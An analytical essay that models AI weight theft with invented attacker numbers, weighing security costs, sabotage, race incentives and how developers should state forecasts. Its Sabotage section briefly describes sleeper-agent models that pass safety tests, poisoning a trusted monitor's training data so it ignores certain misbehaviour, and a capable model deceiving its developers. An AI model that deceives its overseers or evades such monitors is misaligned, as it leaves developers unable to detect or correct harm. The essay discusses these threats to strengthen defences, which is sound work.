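Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies. Companies that do this presumably expect states to attack them and think the right staff can make an attack less likely to succeed. The sceptic who thought it futile to ask for strong security was judging it mainly by whether it would stop a leading state. But a developer faces many possible thieves, and a defence that usually fails against the strongest can still stop most of the others.

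### Fourteen possible thieves

A hypothetical developer faces one top state, three less capable states and ten criminal groups. It can keep its present security or pay for a better programme. All the numbers here are invented.

| Attackers | Yearly chance that each succeeds, present security | Same, better security | Expected thieves, present security | Expected thieves, better security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
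| 1 top state | 90% | 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 lesser states | 50% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 criminal groups | 20% | 1% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| All 14 | | | 4.4 | 1.1 |

If the attackers succeed or fail independently, the chance that nobody gets the weights is the product of their individual chances of failure. With present security that is 0.1 × 0.5³ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, so at least one theft is more than 99 per cent likely. With better security it is 0.3 × 0.9³ × 0.99¹⁰, or about 20 per cent, so at least one theft is about 80 per cent likely. The developer should expect theft either way, but better security cuts the expected number of thieves by three quarters, from 4.4 to 1.1. Very little of that reduction comes from the top state.

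Several real attackers might use the same software flaw, so their chances of success are not independent. This changes the chance of at least one theft. If the top state got in whenever anyone else did, that chance would equal the top state's own, which is 90 per cent before the new programme and 70 per cent after it. The expected number of thieves would be the same as if the attackers were independent, because it is the sum of their individual chances of success. A hidden flaw that made the programme useless against everyone would be a worse problem. A 20 per cent chance of such a flaw would raise the expected number of thieves from 1.1 to about 1.8.

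A leading state would probably guard a stolen copy or share it only with allies, while a criminal group might sell it to anyone. In the example, the chance that at least one criminal group gets the weights falls from 89 to 10 per cent. If each state that stole the model had a 50 per cent chance of letting it leak within the year, the chance of the model ending up in general circulation would fall from 98 to 50 per cent.

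Over five years at the same yearly rates, better security would reduce the average number of attackers who have the weights from 10.6 of the 14 to 2.7. Someone might still object that the weights will leak eventually whatever the developer does, and at least one theft in that period is almost certain even with better security.

### When the programme stops paying

Suppose the programme costs $1 billion a year and every thief causes the same amount of harm. The programme prevents 3.3 thefts a year on average, so it pays for itself if each theft would cause more than about $300 million in harm. Less favourable assumptions raise that threshold.

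| Assumption | Harmful thefts prevented per year | Harm per theft needed to justify $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 3.3 | $300 million |
| The programme works only against criminals | 1.9 | $530 million |
| It has a tenth of the expected effect on every attacker | 0.33 | $3 billion |
| Only the top state would ever try | 0.2 | $5 billion |
| The first thief publishes the weights, so later thefts add no harm | 0.2 | $5 billion |

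Even the $5 billion in the last two rows is only half the $10 billion loss in the earlier example. But counting every thief equally probably makes the programme look better than it is, because a criminal group may not have enough chips to run a large model, and a leading state could do far more with one.

Suppose instead that a theft by the top state would do $4 billion of harm, one by a lesser state $500 million and one by a criminal group $50 million. The programme now prevents about $1.5 billion of harm a year, more than half of it by cutting the top state's chance of stealing the weights by 20 points. If the programme didn't hinder the top state at all, it would prevent only about $700 million and would not be worth its price. The developer should buy it only if it expects the programme to lower the top state's chance by at least eight points.

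On these numbers, fatalism about the top state would justify rejecting the $1 billion programme if the developer could show that no affordable measure hinders such a state. The developer should still look for a cheaper programme aimed at the other thirteen attackers.

The harm from a theft also shrinks if the attacker can get the same abilities another way. Suppose distillation campaigns like those eSecurity Planet reported already gave the top state 80 per cent of what the stolen weights would add. The harm from a theft by that state would fall from $4 billion to $800 million. The programme would then prevent about $860 million of harm a year, too little to justify it, even though it worked as well as before.

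### What security gains when the thief gets in anyway

A later theft usually does less harm. If the top state is equally likely to succeed on any day, a 90 per cent yearly chance of success means it needs about five months on average, and a 70 per cent chance means about ten. How much the extra months help depends on how soon the thief would have had an equally good model of its own. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the best Chinese models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

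If the top state in the example is China and the lag is six and a half months, China gains a head start only if it steals the weights within that time. Better security lowers the chance of such a theft from 71 to 48 per cent. The average head start China gains by stealing falls from 2.8 months to 1.7, counting outcomes with no theft in time as zero.

By the same reasoning, even if nobody could ever steal the weights, the developer would probably have only a year or two before other companies built equally capable models. That time is useful only if someone uses it, for example to make the model safer, prepare defences against its misuse or agree rules with other countries.

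Better security also makes theft less worth attempting. Suppose a criminal group could sell the weights for $50 million. An attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success is worth $10 million to the group, but one with a 1 per cent chance is worth only $500,000. If an attempt costs $2 million, the group will stop trying, and the true risk falls below the 1 per cent in the table. A state is harder to discourage because it can pay more. But its supply of top hackers and undiscovered software flaws is limited, so an attack that uses more of them leaves fewer for other targets.

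A developer that detects a theft can't get the copy back, but it can close the route the thief used and warn the people whose systems the model might attack. Detection can also catch a spy before he reaches anything as valuable as the weights. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and the Justice Department charged him with hiding the device, The Indian Express reports. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Nobody has accused him of taking weights, but a company that never looked for spies would probably not have found the device.

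*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, proposes that American intelligence agencies look for foreign attempts to target AI developers and quickly tell the companies about them. It acknowledges expert doubts that companies can currently keep states out, but still recommends published security guidelines, a lead federal agency and a centre where companies can share information about threats.

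The article describes unreleased models as the main prize, as Banerjee does, and adds that a thief could distil them into smaller models that need fewer chips. A developer therefore has a reason to store its models separately. Suppose it has three, and an intruder can now take all of them at once. The top state then takes an average of 2.7 models a year. If the new programme limits each successful break-in to one model, and the state manages at most one break-in a year, the average falls to 0.7.

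### Sabotage

An attacker can do great damage without stealing anything. The Cipher Brief mentions experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models, which behave harmlessly in safety tests but cause harm later. It suggests that China could use such methods against AI systems meant for American infrastructure or defence.

An attacker might also corrupt the system that monitors the main model instead of the model itself. If a company uses a trusted smaller model to check everything a more capable one does, someone could add false examples to the smaller model's training data and teach it to ignore a particular kind of misbehaviour. If the capable model already tended to deceive its developers, its deception would help the attacker. A company whose capable model behaved well might have fewer controls for detecting that someone had changed it.

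An egress limit does little to prevent sabotage, because it only slows outgoing data and a saboteur needs to send data in. Companies can't restrict incoming data as tightly, since training requires so much of it. Once a developer has made theft difficult, sabotage may be the easier attack. States are probably less interested in damaging a model than in owning one, but measures that keep intruders out, such as fewer accounts and checks on staff, protect against both.

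### What strict security costs researchers

Strict security slows researchers by limiting access and discussion, as Brundage described, and also by making them wait for approval to run an experiment or use a new tool. They lose more time when an automatic system locks them out by mistake. They may also be unable to use the newest model as an assistant, which will slow them more as models approach the ability of human researchers.

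These rules may slow safety research even more than other work. Much safety research consists of giving the most capable available model unusual tasks or training and seeing how it responds, so many people need access to that model. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may also want to export large amounts of data about it, which a limit designed to stop thieves could prevent.

The developer should therefore include the cost of delay in its calculation. If the programme also slowed research at a cost of $600 million a year, its total cost would rise to $1.6 billion, and the harm per theft needed to justify it would rise from $300 million to about $480 million. On the original numbers, the programme would still be worthwhile if each theft did $1 billion of harm, but a developer that left out the delay would underestimate the cost by more than a third.

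Some measures also create new weaknesses. An AI company uses software from many suppliers, including individuals who maintain small tools in their spare time, and an attacker can hide malicious code in any of it. Anthropic has been replacing third-party software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. That leaves outsiders fewer ways to tamper with its systems. But a new internal tool has few users to find and report its flaws, compared with thousands for a popular public one. The company also has to hire people to write the replacements, any of whom could deliberately insert a flaw. AI tools that search code for mistakes should help, though probably not enough to remove the disadvantage within a year or two.

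Culture takes time to change as well. A security team can finish an excellent system and then get many requests for exceptions from colleagues who can't do their work under it. Staff who are used to discussing research freely with friends at other companies have to stop. Brundage's plan to reserve the strictest rules for the most important models would avoid some of this, but a developer needs to introduce those rules well before the models they protect exist.

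### Does partial security bring false confidence?

A developer that has just spent $1 billion on security may feel safe enough to take risks it would otherwise have avoided. In the example, the security programme cuts the expected number of thieves to a quarter. If the developer therefore trained a model that would do more than four times as much harm in each thief's hands, the total expected harm would be greater than without the programme.

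People do trust barriers they haven't checked. The Indian Express reports that three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often changed those tools for their own work, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. OpenAI says it now carries out regular reviews.

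The objection is a good reason to measure the remaining risk. The imaginary developer has no reason to feel safe, because its own figures put the chance of theft after the programme at 80 per cent. It should use that figure, and the 70 per cent for the top state, when it decides what to train and whom to warn. False confidence is more likely in a company that announces new measures and never says how often it expects them to fail. Spending nothing would solve the problem only if companies with poor security were noticeably more cautious about what they built. OpenAI's history gives little sign of such caution. Staff raised concerns about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and it went on to build much more capable models.

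### Could secure weights make the race worse?

Peter Jordan's *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether better security is good at all. Jordan compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any trained model, nobody could profit from training one or gain a military advantage, so only a philanthropist would pay for very advanced AI. If nobody could steal models, the first company or country to build such AI might dominate everyone else, so all would race to be first. He argues that because the real world is somewhere in between, each improvement in security makes investing and racing a little more attractive.

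Another forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, applies the argument to states. A country that can steal the winner's weights soon after losing the race hasn't lost much. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening, which gives states more reason to hurry. The post presents this as one plausible effect and doesn't claim that security does more harm than good.

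The fourteen-attacker example shows that even partial security could have this effect. The developer has a 10 per cent chance of keeping its model from the top state for a year with present security, and a 30 per cent chance with better security. If a year without that rival having the model is worth $20 billion, the expected prize rises from $2 billion to $6 billion. Someone who concludes from the remaining 70 per cent risk that the programme hardly affects the race would be overlooking this increase.

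Jordan raises a problem with his own argument. He thinks states could almost certainly steal models from the leading companies, and that such a theft should wipe out most of the investors' return. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, and he doesn't know why investors were willing to invest.

A developer may still invest partly because it can earn a great deal while others have similar models. According to 80,000 Hours, most Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models for free. These models are only about half a year behind the American ones, yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Customers evidently pay for reliable service, a familiar product and a few months' lead, as well as for an ability nobody else has. If so, theft by a state reduces the developer's return by less than Jordan's argument assumes, and preventing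 it adds less to the incentive to race.

Security can also let the leader slow down, as Stein-Perlman argued, because a thief can't immediately wipe out its lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspects that Anthropic was able to delay partly because American companies had made distillation harder and Chinese ones had begun to fall behind. This is only a guess about distillation, but stopping weight theft should have the same effect. Security could speed up the race by making the lead more valuable or slow it down by making the lead safer, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

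Jordan also says that he left misuse out, and that someone mainly worried about it has a much stronger case for security. This matters a great deal in the example because ten of the fourteen attackers are criminal groups, and stopping them hardly changes what a state gains by winning the race. So even a reader who accepts Jordan's argument should want the part of the programme that stops criminals, and doubt only the part that hinders states. Jordan adds that companies with obviously poor security might decide not to create dangerous abilities because they expect them to be misused. OpenAI's record also counts against that hope.

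### How to keep the forecast from becoming an excuse

A developer that expects theft can show it isn't using the forecast as an excuse by stating how much it thinks protection would reduce the risk. The imaginary developer could say, "We think a leading state has a 90 per cent chance of stealing our weights this year. The programme we are planning would lower that to 70 per cent and nearly eliminate the risk from criminals." A reader could then ask why it hadn't bought the programme.

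No frontier developer appears to have published a pair of figures like this, though some specialists have stated both halves in words. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim judge that defending against ordinary criminals is difficult but not extraordinarily so, and that defending against states is extremely difficult. In his later talk, Ladish said that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights, but he also said "I think we can solve it".

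The developer should also give a date and a budget, since anyone can promise to improve security eventually. Anthropic's Roadmap has dates, and its training delay was a visible sacrifice. Business Today reports that the company had already moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring from the teams that train and run its models. This is a fair substitute for a budget in dollars, because those people could otherwise have helped build its next product. But smaller-scale research and development continued during the delay, so Anthropic gave up less than it would have in a complete halt. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could rule out that Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, someone inside would probably expose it.

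Reports of OpenAI's security effort that summer show why the size of a commitment needs to be stated precisely. Reuters' source spoke of reassigning a quarter of the production engineers, but TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. Reassignment would be a major change of priorities if it lasted, while setting aside some time could mean a few days' work.

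A developer should also say what evidence would change its forecast. Otherwise it can treat every theft as proof that protection is useless and every year without a known theft as proof that it has spent enough. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was "not satisfied" by January, but he didn't say what result would satisfy him. The imaginary developer could be more specific by announcing that it would lower its estimate for the top state from 70 to 60 per cent if skilled testers with an ordinary employee's account failed to copy a dummy file the size of the weights within three months. It could add that if they succeeded within a week, it would raise the estimate and delay its next model.

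Advances in AI are an obvious reason to revise such a forecast. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that people who worry about weight theft have paid too little attention to the powerful AI that developers will have by the time it matters most. This AI, it argues, could make security far easier in several ways besides finding software flaws. Attackers have AI too, though. Hacktron's researchers used an Anthropic model when they broke into OpenAI employees' accounts in July, according to The Indian Express. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. A developer that made its forecast in 2024 should therefore have checked it again by now, without assuming that the outlook has worsened.

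Finally, outsiders should test the defences, because a company has a reason to dismiss them as useless when it wants to spend little, and to overrate them when it has just spent a lot. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access" to evaluate its models, but a group that is good at testing models may not be able to judge whether a spy could copy one.

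OpenAI's arrangement is closer to what a test of theft requires. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, the firm that said it had broken into Anthropic, would use OpenAI's models to test its defences alongside its own staff. It also planned to quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws, according to TechRadar. The announcement came after Reuters asked about OpenAI employees' warnings, so outside pressure may have influenced the timing. OpenAI also chose Cathedral itself, and the public will learn much more if OpenAI discloses which attacks succeeded, how far they got and whether they still work after repairs.
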